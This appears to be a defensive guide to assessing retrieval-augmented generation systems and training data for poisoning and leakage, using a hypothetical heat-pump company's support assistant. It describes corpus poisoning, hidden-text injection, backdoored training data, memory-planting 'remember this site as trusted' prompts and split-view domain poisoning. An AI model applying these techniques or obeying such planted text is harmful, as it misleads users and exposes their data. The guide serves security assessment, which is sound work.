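# Assessing retrieval-augmented generation systems and training data for poisoning and leakage

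## Retrieval corpora, training data, and how each can be poisoned or leak

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an AI application searches a collection of documents, called the retrieval corpus, for each question and passes the passages it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text, called its training data, how to continue text. Researchers introduced RAG in 2020. It spread because it lets a model answer from material that the model's developer never had, such as a company's internal policies, and because editing a document costs far less than retraining a model.

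Retrieval corpora and training data carry the same two risks. Someone may plant material in them to change what the application does (poisoning), or the application may disclose sensitive material that they contain (leakage). OWASP (2026), a non-profit software security foundation, published a new edition of its ten most critical risks for language-model applications in August. Prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the text it reads, is first on the list and disclosure of sensitive information is second, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Data and model poisoning appears lower on the list, as do weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, the numerical representations of text used in the search.

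### From a shared drive to an answer

Suppose a company's personnel department keeps its travel policy on a shared drive, as an eight-page PDF in which one sentence caps hotel spending at €150 a night. Some weeks later, an employee asks the company's assistant how much she may spend on a hotel in Lyon. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, divides the path from the PDF to the assistant's answer into indexing, retrieval and generation. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the same path into six stages and marks the points where an attacker can interfere.

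Indexing begins when a connector, a program that copies files from where people keep them, collects the PDF and everything else its settings cover. On a shared drive, that may well include drafts, old versions and files that outsiders sent in.

A parser then pulls plain text out of the PDF. From then on the system works with that text, which can differ from what a person sees on the page. For example, the parser extracts white text on a white background even though a reader can't see it. Xu and colleagues list a toolkit, PhantomText, that hides its payload at this loading step.

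Next the software splits the text into passages, or chunks, of perhaps a few hundred words. Shorter passages make search more precise and bring in less irrelevant text, but they lose context. Many systems let neighbouring passages overlap as a compromise. If the heading "Staff based in Germany" falls into one passage and the €150 sentence into the next, the assistant may quote the German limit to everybody, even without an attack. Splitting also affects searches for sensitive data, because a scan that takes one passage at a time can fail to connect a patient's name in one with the diagnosis in the next.

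An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, called its embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. To complete the index, a vector database stores each embedding with its passage, normally along with the file name and a few other details.

When the employee types her question, the embedding model turns it into numbers as well, and the system looks for the stored passages closest to it. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

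cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the embedding of the question and d is the embedding of a passage. The dot product q · d is found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and ‖q‖ is the length of q, the square root of the sum of its squares. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the question is (3, 4), the hotel passage is (4, 3) and a passage about parking is (5, 0), the hotel passage scores 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96 and the parking passage scores 15 / (5 × 5) = 0.60. The system ranks the passages by score and keeps the top k, where the developer chooses k. Some retrievers use the dot product alone, as Tran, Dang and colleagues explain in *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026). This gives passages whose embeddings have larger numbers an advantage that the cosine would remove.

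The score depends only on the two lists of numbers, not on who wrote the passage, when they wrote it, or whether it is true, and corpus poisoning exploits this. The basic method also has no minimum score, so it returns the k highest-scoring passages even if the corpus contains nothing useful. Some systems add a second ranking step to filter out the irrelevant ones.

The software then assembles the prompt, the full text that goes to the language model, from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the k passages and the question. Tran and colleagues write the last step as y = F(q, R(q, D), P). Here q is the question as text, D is the corpus, R(q, D) is the set of retrieved passages, P is the instructions, F is the language model and y is the answer. In this case the answer is €150, perhaps with a link to the PDF.

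The model receives its instructions and the retrieved passages together, as one stretch of text. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue of attacks on AI systems, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace many weaknesses of language-model applications to this shared channel. They compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database executes text that someone typed into a form.

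### From a web page to a model's weights

The behaviour of the language model in that system depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training usually has two phases.

Suppose a hobbyist publishes a page about repairing bicycles. A crawler copies it, the developer's filters let it through, and it becomes a few thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) in a pretraining set. During pretraining, the model predicts each next token, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the token actually on the page slightly more likely. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens to use computing power most efficiently. No one reads that much text before training. Some dataset publishers distribute only a list of web addresses, so an attacker who buys one of the listed domains can decide what later downloaders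 receive.

Fine-tuning comes after pretraining and uses far less data, much of which people have written or labelled for the purpose. A firm might take 5,000 old support tickets, label each one "urgent" or "routine", and train the model further until its labels mostly match the human ones. Developers of chat assistants fine-tune on ideal answers that people wrote, and then on people's comparisons between alternative answers. Staff can realistically read all 5,000 tickets, which nobody can do with a pretraining set. But fine-tuning is also the stage where a company is most likely to train a model on its own customers' data.

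Different organisations often carry out the different steps. A company that runs a RAG system may rent or download a model and do no training itself. It can inspect its own corpus line by line but not the pretraining data, so it has to rely on the developer's account of that data and on tests of the finished model.

### The four cases

The retrieval corpus and the training data can each be poisoned or leak, which makes four cases. The first is a poisoned corpus. For example, somebody with write access to the travel folder adds a page that gives the hotel limit as €400, and the assistant repeats it. For this to work, the search must rank the page in the top k, and the model must then use it instead of the genuine policy. PoisonedRAG, a published attack, uses passages written to meet both conditions.

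Poisoned training data affects a model's behaviour by changing its weights. Vassilev and colleagues cite code-suggestion models poisoned to suggest insecure code. An attacker may need only a small amount of poisoned data. In a 2025 experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour.

A bug in Microsoft 365 Copilot caused a corpus leak, or something close to one, in early 2026. The assistant searches a firm's emails and documents, and administrators can label messages as confidential to keep it from using them. According to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, the bug let Copilot Chat summarise labelled emails in users' Drafts and Sent Items folders. Microsoft replied that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. That limits the harm, but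 existing permissions are loose in many firms. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, reports security experts' view that the problem is how much employees already have permission to see.

A model can leak its training data even without a retrieval corpus. Researchers have recovered training text from GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, just by prompting it. If a firm fine-tunes a model on support tickets, the model could reveal one customer's address to another in the same way.

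These cases can overlap. Tran and colleagues describe an attack that poisons the language model's fine-tuning so that trigger prompts make it output specific retrieved documents, with success rates of up to 94%. The poisoned training data causes the corpus to leak, so an assessor who examined only the corpus would find nothing wrong. Attackers can also poison the training of embedding models. TrojanRAG, for example, trains the retriever to return the attacker's text when a question contains a trigger.

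Sources define "data poisoning" differently. NIST's glossary limits the term to training data and calls it indirect prompt injection when someone manipulates documents that a model takes in at run time. The latter term fits a page of hidden instructions better than a page with a false hotel limit. Bodea and colleagues use "data poisoning" for both training and retrieval data. Two assessments that both report "no data poisoning" may therefore have examined different things.

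Published defences also focus least on the corpus, where most of the known attacks begin. Of the 64 papers that Xu and colleagues classify as mainly about attacks on RAG, 42 cover attacks that plant content before retrieval and 16 cover attempts to extract or infer private content. Of 56 papers on defences, only four act mainly on the corpus itself, by checking its integrity and origin or by repairing it.

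### Deleting a document, retraining a model

The false travel page affects an answer only when somebody asks a question that retrieves it. If the system logs the passages used for each answer, an investigator can trace a wrong answer to the page, and an administrator can delete the page within minutes so that it doesn't affect later answers.

When someone deletes a file from the shared drive, its passages and embeddings stay in the vector database until the software updates the index, and other copies may survive elsewhere. Tran and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration in which Copilot exposed content from a confidential document that its owner had supposedly deleted.

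Deleting a training example from the dataset does not change a model that has already learned from it. The weights also don't record which examples contributed to which answer, so it is hard to trace a bad answer to its source. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish two kinds of machine unlearning. Exact unlearning retrains the model without the offending data, either from scratch or from a checkpoint saved before the data was added. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights to remove the data's influence, which takes less computation but gives weaker guarantees. Further training on clean data does not reliably remove backdoors, because researchers have found some that persist through later fine-tuning and even through additional safety training.

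Retraining may take an afternoon for a firm that fine-tuned a small model on 5,000 tickets, but a firm that rents a frontier model can't retrain it and has to either change models or put filters around the one it has.

### Terms and error rates

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Text in the material a model reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its operator or user | A CV contains a hidden line telling the screening assistant to recommend the applicant |
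| Backdoor | A learned behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present | A model writes sound code until a request mentions a certain product name |
| Memorisation | A model's retention of specific training text closely enough to reproduce it | Given the opening of a customer's letter, a model completes it word for word |
| Extraction | Recovering stored or memorised text by querying the system | A user pieces together a pay list from the answers to forty questions |
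| Membership inference | Working out from a system's responses whether a given document is in its corpus or training set | An insurer learns that a man's record was in the data of a rare-disease study |
| Canary | A unique harmless text placed in data on purpose, so that its later appearance reveals a leak | An invented supplier's name from a restricted file turns up in an intern's chat |
| Provenance | The record of where an item came from and what has happened to it since | A log shows that a contractor replaced page 3 of the travel policy in May |
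| Attack success rate | The share of targeted questions on which the system gives the answer the attacker wanted | 20 of 50 questions: 40% |
| False positive rate | The share of clean items that a detector wrongly flags | 10 of 1,000 clean passages: 1% |
| False negative rate | The share of poisoned or sensitive items that a detector misses | 2 of 20 poisoned passages: 10% |

Memorisation is a property of a model, whether or not anyone ever extracts the memorised text. Membership inference recovers no text, but the fact that something is in a dataset can itself be secret, as the insurer's case shows. Tran and colleagues also use "backdoor" for planted documents that are retrieved only when a question contains the trigger. Such a document does not change the model's weights, and deleting it ends the effect.

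The attack success rate on a RAG system is the rate at which the search retrieves the planted page, multiplied by the rate at which the model then gives the attacker's answer. If the search retrieves the page for 40 of 50 targeted questions (80%) and the model gives the attacker's answer on 20 of those 40 (50%), the attack success rate is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Another system could have the same success rate if its search retrieved the page less often but its model almost always gave the attacker's answer when the page was retrieved, and that system would need a different fix.

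People misread the two detector rates more often, because poisoned items are rare. If the detector from the table, with its 1% false positives and 10% false negatives, scans a corpus of 100,000 passages of which 20 are poisoned, it finds 18 of them but also flags about 1,000 clean passages. A reviewer will therefore open about 57 flagged passages for each poisoned one. A stricter threshold would flag fewer passages but miss more poisoned ones. On a live corpus, nobody can measure the false negative rate directly, since that would require already knowing every poisoned passage in it. Assessors estimate it by planting their own poisoned passages and counting how many the detector catches, and the estimate is reliable only to the extent that a real attacker's passages resemble theirs.

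## Setting the scope of an assessment

An assessor starts by writing a plan that lists the data the system uses, the compromises to look for, the access available and how much checking will be enough. Ward and Harguess (2025), in *Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, divide the assessment of a typical company assistant into five stages. They define the scope, break the system into components and data flows, identify threats, rank the risks, and finally add controls and measure the risk that remains. If the company has no diagram of its system, they suggest reconstructing one from the source code and other technical records.

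### Mapping the data stores

A data store here is any place that holds text the system may later read or learn from. The assessor records who can write to each store, who can open it directly, and which users receive answers drawn from it.

A hypothetical company sells heat pumps. Its support assistant answers customers on the website and drafts replies for the company's 60 support staff. It searches a staff wiki, an archive of customer tickets and a weekly crawl of 40 installer forums and supplier sites. It also has a long-term memory of notes that it saves in one conversation and reads in later ones. The company rents the language model that writes the answers, but has fine-tuned its own small model on 5,000 old tickets to sort new ones into urgent and routine.

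| Data store | Who can write to it | Who can open it directly | Whose questions it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki | 300 employees, 12 contractors | The same people | Customers and support staff |
| Ticket archive | Anyone who emails the support address; support staff | Support staff | Customers and support staff |
| Web crawl | Anyone who can post on the 40 sites; the owners of the domains | The public | Customers and support staff |
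| Vector database | The indexing program; two engineers | Two engineers; a backup contractor | Customers and support staff |
| Long-term memory | The assistant, from anything it reads during a conversation | Two engineers; each customer, for notes about that customer | The customer concerned, but notes on common faults serve everybody |
| Fine-tuning set | Customers who wrote the tickets; a labelling firm | Two engineers; the labelling firm | Everyone whose ticket the small model sorts |
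| Conversation logs | The assistant | Two engineers; an analytics firm | Nobody, unless the company trains on them later |

The assessor can find possible leaks by comparing the last two columns. If a store serves people who couldn't open the original, the assistant may give them its contents. Only support staff can read the tickets, but the assistant answers customers from the whole archive, so one customer's address could appear in another's answer. Customers can't open the wiki either. The company accepted that the assistant would share the installation manuals with them, but probably didn't think about the page that gives the maximum discount staff may offer. The wiki should therefore have two rows, one for each set of permissions, and any other store where permissions differ between folders should be split the same way.

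The assessor looks for poisoning routes by comparing who can add text to the system's data with who receives its answers. For example, anyone with an email address can put text into the ticket archive, and that text can reach every customer.

People can also write to a store indirectly, through another store that feeds it. Suppose a script copies the solutions in closed tickets to a wiki page on known faults. Only employees and contractors have permission to edit the wiki, but a customer's wording can end up there under a staff member's name. An assessor who reads only the permission settings will miss this. The settings also show only current permissions. Joint government guidance on AI data security recommends that organisations keep provenance records that cover the past.

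The OWASP AI Exchange guide *AI security testing* recommends testing through the access a real attacker would have, such as a wiki edit, a shared-drive upload, a ticket comment or a crawled page. In Ward and Harguess's attack sequence, an outsider needs five preparatory steps, including reconnaissance and working out how the system is built, before poisoning anything at the sixth. An insider can start at the sixth, and so can an employee who unknowingly uploads a compromised file. The distinction between outsiders and insiders is weaker for a support assistant, because the ticket archive accepts text from outsiders by design. For this system, it makes more sense to group people by what they can write to than by whether they work for the company.

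### Planted recommendations in assistants' memory

Long-term memory is easy to leave out of an assessment's scope because nobody deliberately uploads files to it. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) shows that businesses already try to write to it. Over 60 days, the company's security researchers reviewed AI-related web addresses in email traffic. They found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, designed to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory.

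The prompts were in links and buttons that offered an AI summary of a page. Clicking one opened the user's own assistant with a prompt already filled in from the web address. The prompt contained a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source, or something similar. According to Microsoft, real businesses were behind every case, and one example involved a security vendor. Several prompts promoted health or financial sites. The technique takes very little skill because website owners can install free software that produces the buttons.

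This is good evidence that companies try this, but weaker evidence that it works. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases testers could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The count comes from email, so it leaves out buttons that nobody emailed. Microsoft also sells the security products for which the report supplies search queries. The prompts targeted the memory of individual users' assistants, so the figures don't measure how often anyone poisons a company's retrieval corpus. Researchers have measured memory poisoning separately, in controlled experiments.

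The outsider never had write access to the assistant's memory; the link used the access of the user who clicked it. If the heat pump company's assistant accepts prompts from web addresses, its map should therefore include anyone who can get a customer to click a link as a possible writer to memory. Microsoft also warns that an assistant that has learned to trust a site with comments or forums may extend that trust to whatever strangers post there. Security staff can look for past attempts by searching email and web logs for assistant web addresses containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source".

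### The compromises to look for

The next part of the plan uses the map to list specific things that could go wrong. Two public catalogues help other people compare the results. One is the 2026 edition of the OWASP Top 10. The other is ATLAS, in which MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, describes techniques for attacking AI systems and gives each one an identifier.

| Compromise | Example in the support assistant | ATLAS technique | OWASP 2026 entry |
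|---|---|---|---|
| False answer to a chosen question | A forum post gives a dangerous refrigerant pressure, and the assistant repeats it | RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070) | Data and model poisoning (LLM05); misinformation (LLM07); vector and embedding weaknesses (LLM09) |
| Planted instructions | Hidden text in a ticket makes the assistant recommend one repair firm | RAG Poisoning; LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) | Prompt injection (LLM01) |
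| Refusal or degraded service | A planted page makes the assistant decline all warranty questions | RAG Poisoning; Denial of AI Service (AML.T0029) | Vector and embedding weaknesses (LLM09) |
| Backdoor | The small model marks every ticket with a certain phrase as routine | Poison Training Data (AML.T0020) | Data and model poisoning (LLM05); supply chain (LLM04) for a model from outside |
| Disclosed documents | A customer receives part of somebody else's ticket | LLM Data Leakage (AML.T0057) | Sensitive information disclosure (LLM02); vector and embedding weaknesses (LLM09) |
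| Harvested credentials | A user asks for passwords that installers once pasted into tickets | RAG Credential Harvesting (AML.T0082) | Sensitive information disclosure (LLM02) |
| Planted document that causes disclosure | A crawled page makes the assistant put ticket text into a link to the attacker's server | RAG Poisoning; LLM Prompt Injection; LLM Data Leakage | Prompt injection (LLM01); sensitive information disclosure (LLM02); improper output handling (LLM10) |

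EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers disclosed in 2025, belongs in the last row. An assessor who tests for poisoning and leaks separately might miss that case, because the customer asks an innocent question and the attacker never talks to the assistant.

The same ATLAS technique, AML.T0070, appears in four of the seven rows because MITRE's *RAG Poisoning* defines it broadly. The planted content may be false information, instructions to the model, or false entries, meaning text that imitates a separate retrieved document. Assessors who report a test for AML.T0070 should therefore say which of these they planted. The refusal row has no exact match because Denial of AI Service mainly describes flooding a system with requests, whereas a single planted page can cause a refusal. MITRE also maintains D3FEND, a catalogue of defences, but its page for RAG Poisoning does not yet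 list any artifacts, which D3FEND uses to link attacks to countermeasures.

False answers, planted instructions and refusals can also arrive through the assistant's memory. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), now at release 2026.07, lists this technique as AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory (AML.T0080.000). Microsoft's report uses that name in one place and calls the parent technique "Memory Poisoning" in another, so it is safer to record the identifier and the ATLAS release.

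OWASP's category numbers cause more confusion because they can change between editions. The 2026 edition kept all ten categories but renumbered eight of them, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. LLM08 meant vector and embedding weaknesses in 2025 and now means hidden context exposure, which covers system prompts and other text that users shouldn't see. LLM04 was data and model poisoning and is now supply chain. Someone using the 2026 list could therefore read "LLM04: passed" in an older report as a supply chain result, when the test was for poisoning.

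OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* covers both poisoned content and leakage, including leaks between groups that share a database and the recovery of source text from stored embeddings. According to SC Media, the 2026 version warns that one customer may be able to infer something about another's documents even when the login system works properly.

The plan should also rank the seven compromises. OWASP's order is a poor substitute because it averages over many kinds of application, and the company being assessed has only one. OWASP (2026) did check its experts' judgment against thousands of recorded incidents, but the two didn't always agree. Misinformation rose two places, and Invicti, a security-testing company, considers even that too low in its analysis, *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*.

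Ward and Harguess score a risk by multiplying its likelihood by its impact. On scales from 1 to 5, the false refrigerant pressure might score 2 × 5 = 10 and the promoted repair firm 4 × 2 = 8. These scores are guesses, and multiplying can hide important differences, since a rare disaster (1 × 5) scores the same as a constant nuisance (5 × 1). The criteria in OWASP AI Exchange include whether a problem crosses a permission boundary, whether it affects one document or a shared source, and whether the system can act on what it reads. The last criterion could change the whole ranking, because planted instructions would move to the top if the company let the assistant issue refunds.

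### The OWASP AI Testing Guide

The Top 10 names risks without giving a full test procedure for each. OWASP released version 1.0 of its AI Testing Guide for that purpose in November 2025, according to Srivastava, in *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*. The guide groups its tests under application, model, infrastructure and data. OWASP lists five data tests:

- AITG-DAT-01, training data exposure
- AITG-DAT-02, runtime exfiltration, or data leaving the system while it runs
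- AITG-DAT-03, dataset diversity and coverage
- AITG-DAT-04, harmful content in data
- AITG-DAT-05, data minimisation and consent, which concerns whether the organisation holds more personal data than it needs or has permission to use

Of the five data tests in the OWASP guide, the first two deal with leakage, and the last bears on how much there is to leak. None has poisoning in its title. The guide puts poisoned training sets under the model tests (AITG-MOD-03) and fine-tuning poisoning under infrastructure (AITG-INF-05). For a retrieval corpus, the closest matches are two application tests, indirect prompt injection (AITG-APP-02) and embedding manipulation (AITG-APP-08). A client who orders "the OWASP data tests" may expect them to cover poisoning, so the plan should list tests by identifier. It should also include a test for a plain false statement in a retrieved page, which no title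 in the guide mentions. The guide is still an incubator project, OWASP's label for its younger projects.

### What each kind of access allows

| Access | What the assessor can test | What the assessor can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Whether answers repeat false statements or disclose documents; some membership inference | What else the corpus contains; whether a failed attack failed in the search or in the model |
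| Vector database | Which passages the search returns for each user; whether deleted files remain; whether embeddings reveal their text | Where a passage came from, unless the database stores that; what the parser left out |
| Source data or training data | Origins, hidden text, personal data and credentials, in samples or across the whole set | What the system does with the data |
| Model weights | How probable the model finds a given text; possible triggers; changes between versions | What the training data contained, apart from what the model reveals |

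The difference between the first two rows affects the verdict as well as the amount of work. Suppose a customer asks about a neighbour's repair, the search returns the neighbour's ticket, and the model declines to discuss it. With queries only, the assessor sees a refusal and passes the system. With access to the vector database, the assessor can run the search under the customer's account and see that it returns the ticket. OWASP AI Exchange counts this as a failure whatever the model says next, because the text has already crossed the permission boundary. A different prompt might lead the model to reveal the ticket's contents.

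Assessors should ask for more access than the attackers they imitate would have. An attacker can spend months on one system, while an assessor may have two weeks, and inspecting the data directly makes up for some of the missing time. OWASP AI Exchange adds that the team needs people who understand search systems as well as people who can attack them, since many RAG failures are configuration errors, such as permissions that were never carried over to the index.

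Access may differ between parts of a single system. The heat pump company can provide its source data, its vector database and the weights of its small sorting model, but it can only send queries to the large model it rents. It can therefore examine the small model for a backdoor much more closely than the large one. The plan should record this difference before testing starts, or readers may assume that both models were examined equally closely.

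### How many items to check

OWASP AI Exchange asks testers to set minimum coverage in advance, specifying which sources, retrieval settings and permission boundaries they will test and on what scale. It treats any untested route into the corpus as a finding to report. If the analytics firm refuses to let anyone inspect its copy of the heat pump company's logs, the testers should note that in the report.

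For sensitive data, a random sample gives a useful estimate. Suppose a share p of the items in a store contain a problem, such as a password. The chance that a random sample of n items includes none of them is about (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, the largest share that a clean sample leaves reasonably plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a random sample of 3,000 items contains no passwords, the 95% upper bound on the share of items in the corpus that contain one is about 0.1%. If the true share were any higher, fewer than one such sample in twenty would contain none. In a corpus of a million items, 0.1% is 1,000 items, so a clean sample of 3,000 doesn't show that the corpus contains no passwords. If one item in the sample contains a password, the bound rises to about 0.16%.

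The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every problem. If the reviewer misses one in five, the sample is effectively smaller, and the bound rises to 0.125%, or 1,250 items in a million.

It also applies only to the store as a whole. Suppose the assistant's corpus has a million items and the assessor draws 3,000 from all of it at random. The expected result, if every item is clean, looks like this:

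| Store | Items | Items in the sample | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 900,000 | 2,700 | 0.11% |
| Crawled pages | 95,000 | 285 | 1.0% |
| Wiki pages | 5,000 | 15 | 18% |

An assessor can learn almost nothing about the wiki from fifteen clean pages. The assessor should draw a separate sample from each store, or have software scan all 5,000 wiki pages and reserve manual review for the tickets.

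The same formula works for repeated attack tests. If an attack fails 50 times out of 50, its true success rate could still be about 6%. This figure applies only to that attack under the same settings, and a stronger attack may succeed more often.

Random sampling is nearly useless for finding poison. Take a corpus of 2.68 million documents with five poisoned ones, about the size of one corpus in the PoisonedRAG experiments and the number of passages its authors planted for each question. A random sample of 10,000 includes at least one of the five with probability

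1 − (1 − 10,000/2,680,000)⁵ ≈ 1.9%

The assessor would have to read about 45% of the corpus, or 1.2 million documents, for a 95% chance of finding a poisoned one. A clean sample of 10,000 documents doesn't help either, because it limits the poisoned share only to about 0.03%, which still allows 800 poisoned documents.

A single poisoned document can do its full damage if it ranks high enough for one question, whereas a credential leak tends to get worse as more documents contain credentials. Because a poisoned document must rank high, the assessor can look for it by listing the questions an attacker would care about, running the search for each, and reading the results. For the heat pump company, these questions might cover refrigerant pressures, refunds and the bank details for payments. With 200 questions and ten results each, a reviewer has at most 2,000 passages to read. The method misses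 attacks on questions that nobody listed, so the plan should record who chose the 200 questions and why.

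## Checking where the data came from and who could change it

An assessor can learn a lot about a data store before reading any of it by comparing the company's records of where the data came from with what is actually in the store. Software can run most of these checks on every item, which avoids the risk that a sample will miss a handful of poisoned documents. But these checks can't show that a document is true or harmless.

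| Check | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Source list | Where the company meant the data to come from | Whether anything else got in |
| Cryptographic hash | The file is identical to the one somebody hashed earlier | Whether the file was already poisoned by then |
| Digital signature | The holder of a particular key approved this exact file | Whether the holder was honest and careful, and still had sole control of the key |
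| Append-only log | The order of the recorded changes, and that nobody has rewritten the record | Changes that nobody recorded |
| Version history | Which account changed what, and when | Who was using the account, and whether an administrator edited the history |

An assessor checks a source list mostly by counting. If the heat pump company's list has 40 sites and its database holds pages from 43 domains, the assessor looks at the three extra domains, which often come from redirects.

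The hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number. Changing one comma produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same number. If the company hashes an installation manual on 1 March and gets the same result in October, the manual hasn't changed in between. But the hashes will also match if somebody broke into the manufacturer's website in February and altered a refrigerant pressure before the company first hashed the manual. The company also has to keep the hash where people who can edit the manual can't change it, or an attacker could replace both.

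Hashing the original files isn't enough in a RAG system, because the assistant answers from passages in the vector database, and an engineer could alter those without touching the files. The assessor can run the parser and splitter again on the original files, hash the resulting passages, and compare the hashes with those of the stored passages. Stored passages without a match may be left over from deleted files or an older version of the parser, or somebody may have added them by hand.

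A signature ties a hash to whoever holds a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. It matters who signs and when. If the indexing program signs every file it collects, a poisoned forum post gets a valid signature, just as a genuine manual does.

In an append-only log, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so rewriting an old entry changes every hash that follows. This helps detect tampering only if someone outside the team that runs the log keeps a recent copy to compare it with.

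### What the security agencies recommend

The US National Security Agency (NSA) published the joint guidance *AI Data Security* in May 2025 with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The first three of its ten practices concern provenance and integrity, while several others are ordinary security measures such as encryption and secure deletion. The agencies want organisations to track data's origins in a signed, append-only ledger, to verify hashes whenever data has been stored or moved, and to sign the original version of a dataset. Whoever makes a later revision should sign that too. Before a training run, the software should verify the database's certificate. If verification fails, the agencies recommend stopping the run and auditing the whole database.

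A ledger that nobody can delete from is hard to reconcile with the need to remove old or personal data, as the agencies partly acknowledge. One workaround is to log only each document's hash and keep the text elsewhere, where staff can delete it.

The heat pump company can't inspect the training data of a model it rents. For such models, the NSA and its partner agencies suggest requiring the provider to formally certify that its systems are free from known compromised data. The word "known" weakens this a lot, because a provider that never looked could sign in good faith. The agencies also say that providers should ideally describe their filtering methods and supply test results, which seems the better thing to ask for.

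Later guidance with wider backing covers the whole AI supply chain. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) first published it in October 2025, and agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US joined it for a revised version in March 2026. The list of changes in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026) includes a new section on quarantine, which advises organisations to keep outside data on isolated systems and scan it for malicious content, poisoning and watermarks before moving it to internal ones.

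NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* asks organisations to keep an AI bill of materials, which is an inventory of an AI system's components. It cautions that hashes and signatures show only that data matches what its source published, so they don't detect changes made before publication. It states that adversaries are already poisoning training data but names no dataset or victim.

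### RAGShield: provenance checks on a retrieval corpus

*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) presents a system that applies these checks to the document collections of government agencies. Each document needs a signed record containing the hash of its text, its source, a trust score for that source, the identity of the signing key and the time. Before hashing, the software strips out invisible characters and hidden text. It flags the document if this removes more than 5% of the content and blocks it if this removes more than 20%.

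The trust score τ runs from 1.0 for sources such as the US Code, through 0.8 for agency publications and 0.3 for public comments, to 0.1 for unsigned older material. It then affects the search ranking:

score′(q, d) = sim(q, d) × τ(d)^α

Here sim is the similarity between the question and the document, and α sets how much trust affects the score. With α = 1, an unsigned page with a similarity of 0.96 scores only 0.096, while an agency page with a similarity of 0.70 scores 0.56. An attacker can't make up that difference with better wording. But correct unsigned pages get the same penalty, and most company documents are unsigned. For unsigned documents, Patil proposes weaker checks, each with a cap on the trust score: 0.5 for confirming the web address, 0.6 for recording a hash on arrival, and 0.8 for cross-checking against several official sources.

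Patil tested the design on 500 Wikipedia passages, using 200 questions and 63 attack documents. In a separate test, an insider could alter 20 existing passages. The results below are attack success rates.

| Attacker | No defence | Provenance only | Content checks only | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no signature | 13.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Outsider with a forged signature | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
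| Insider with a valid key | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attacker who hides text in a file | 8.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider who knows how the defence works | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider who edits existing passages | not reported | not reported | not reported | 17.5% |

Provenance made no difference against an insider who added documents with a valid key. Even without provenance, the content checks, which compare each new document with the existing ones, stopped all five attacks that added documents, so the experiment can't show how much provenance adds to them. The attacks were also weak. They succeeded at most 13% of the time with no defence, whereas Patil cites a success rate above 90% for PoisonedRAG. The signatures were simulated, and the corpus was very small, with only 500 passages.

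The last row of the table matters most for an assessor. The insider changed one number in each passage, such as 1788 to 1789, and the edited passages had an average similarity of 0.9964 to the originals. The content checks ran only on new documents, so they missed every edit. Comparing each passage's hash with one recorded at deployment should catch these edits. Patil proposes this but doesn't report testing it. Somebody would then have to approve every legitimate edit, which is realistic for a few hundred safety manuals but much less so for a busy wiki.

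The content checks also rely on the corpus being clean to begin with. When Patil poisoned 2% of the corpus beforehand, no later attack succeeded, but the success rate was 5.7% with 5% of the corpus poisoned and 12.9% with 10% or more. An organisation should therefore search its corpus for poison before using that corpus as the reference copy.

Patil also derives a bound on the success rate of an attacker who can't forge signatures. The bound falls in proportion to the share of documents with valid records. This looks wrong for partly signed corpora. If the system still accepts some unsigned documents, an attacker needs only a few of them to rank highly for the chosen question, however many other documents are signed. Signing 90% of a corpus therefore doesn't necessarily remove 90% of the risk.

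### Links whose content changes

Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses. Image collections usually take this form because of copyright and storage costs. Users may therefore download the content years after the publisher looked at it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how much an attacker could gain from this delay by buying lapsed domains. They call the attack split-view poisoning because the publisher and the user see different content at the same address.

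"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" reports a 2022 check of the domains in ten image datasets. Anyone who buys an expired domain can change the images served from it. Expired domains hosted 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images, and 6.48% of those in PubFig, a much older set of faces. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of each dataset. New datasets are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took almost a year to collect, and on the day of its release, domains that could be bought for less than $1,000 in total already hosted 0.1% of its images.

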